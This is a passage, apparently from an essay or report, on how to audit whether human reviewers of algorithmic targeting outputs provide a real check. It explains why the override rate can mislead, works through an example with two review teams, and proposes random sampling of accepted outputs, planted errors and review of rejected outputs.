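| Do they have independent information? | Sources they opened that the software did not use |
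| Are they competent? | Their score on cases with known answers, with and without the software |
| Can they refuse? | Whether a refusal stops the action, and what happened to people who refused |
| How often do they refuse correctly? | The share of wrong outputs they reject and of right outputs they accept |

A competent user knows what the system leaves out. Just Security gives the example of an infrared satellite image, which contains no information about colour. If an object's colour would show whether it was civilian, the user needs to know that the image cannot show this.

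Formal authority to refuse an algorithm's output may have little effect in practice. If an analyst must justify every refusal to a superior but never an acceptance, she has a reason to accept doubtful outputs. A fairer rule would require the same explanation for a random selection of refusals and acceptances.

To answer the last question, the organisation needs a log of each output, the reviewer's first judgement, the final decision and what later turned out to be true. Many would be tempted to use the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject, because it is easy to count. But a low override rate could mean that the software is good or that the reviewers are careless. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 outputs:

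| | Good software, careful reviewers | Poor software, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 18 | 18 |
| Right outputs rejected | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 2 | 182 |

Both teams override 2% of outputs, and 90% of those overrides are justified, so even a careful study of every rejected output could not tell the teams apart. But if auditors checked 100 randomly chosen accepted outputs from each team, they would probably find no errors in the first team's sample and about 19 in the second's. Managers could instead plant 50 wrong outputs, of which the first team would catch about 45 and the second about 5.

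Auditors should also examine a sample of the rejected outputs, because mistakes there are less likely to be discovered. Someone may eventually report that a force bombed a water tank by mistake, but if an analyst rejects an image of a real launcher, the launcher may move away before anyone looks again. The decision will then stay in the log as a successful human check unless somebody goes back to the image.
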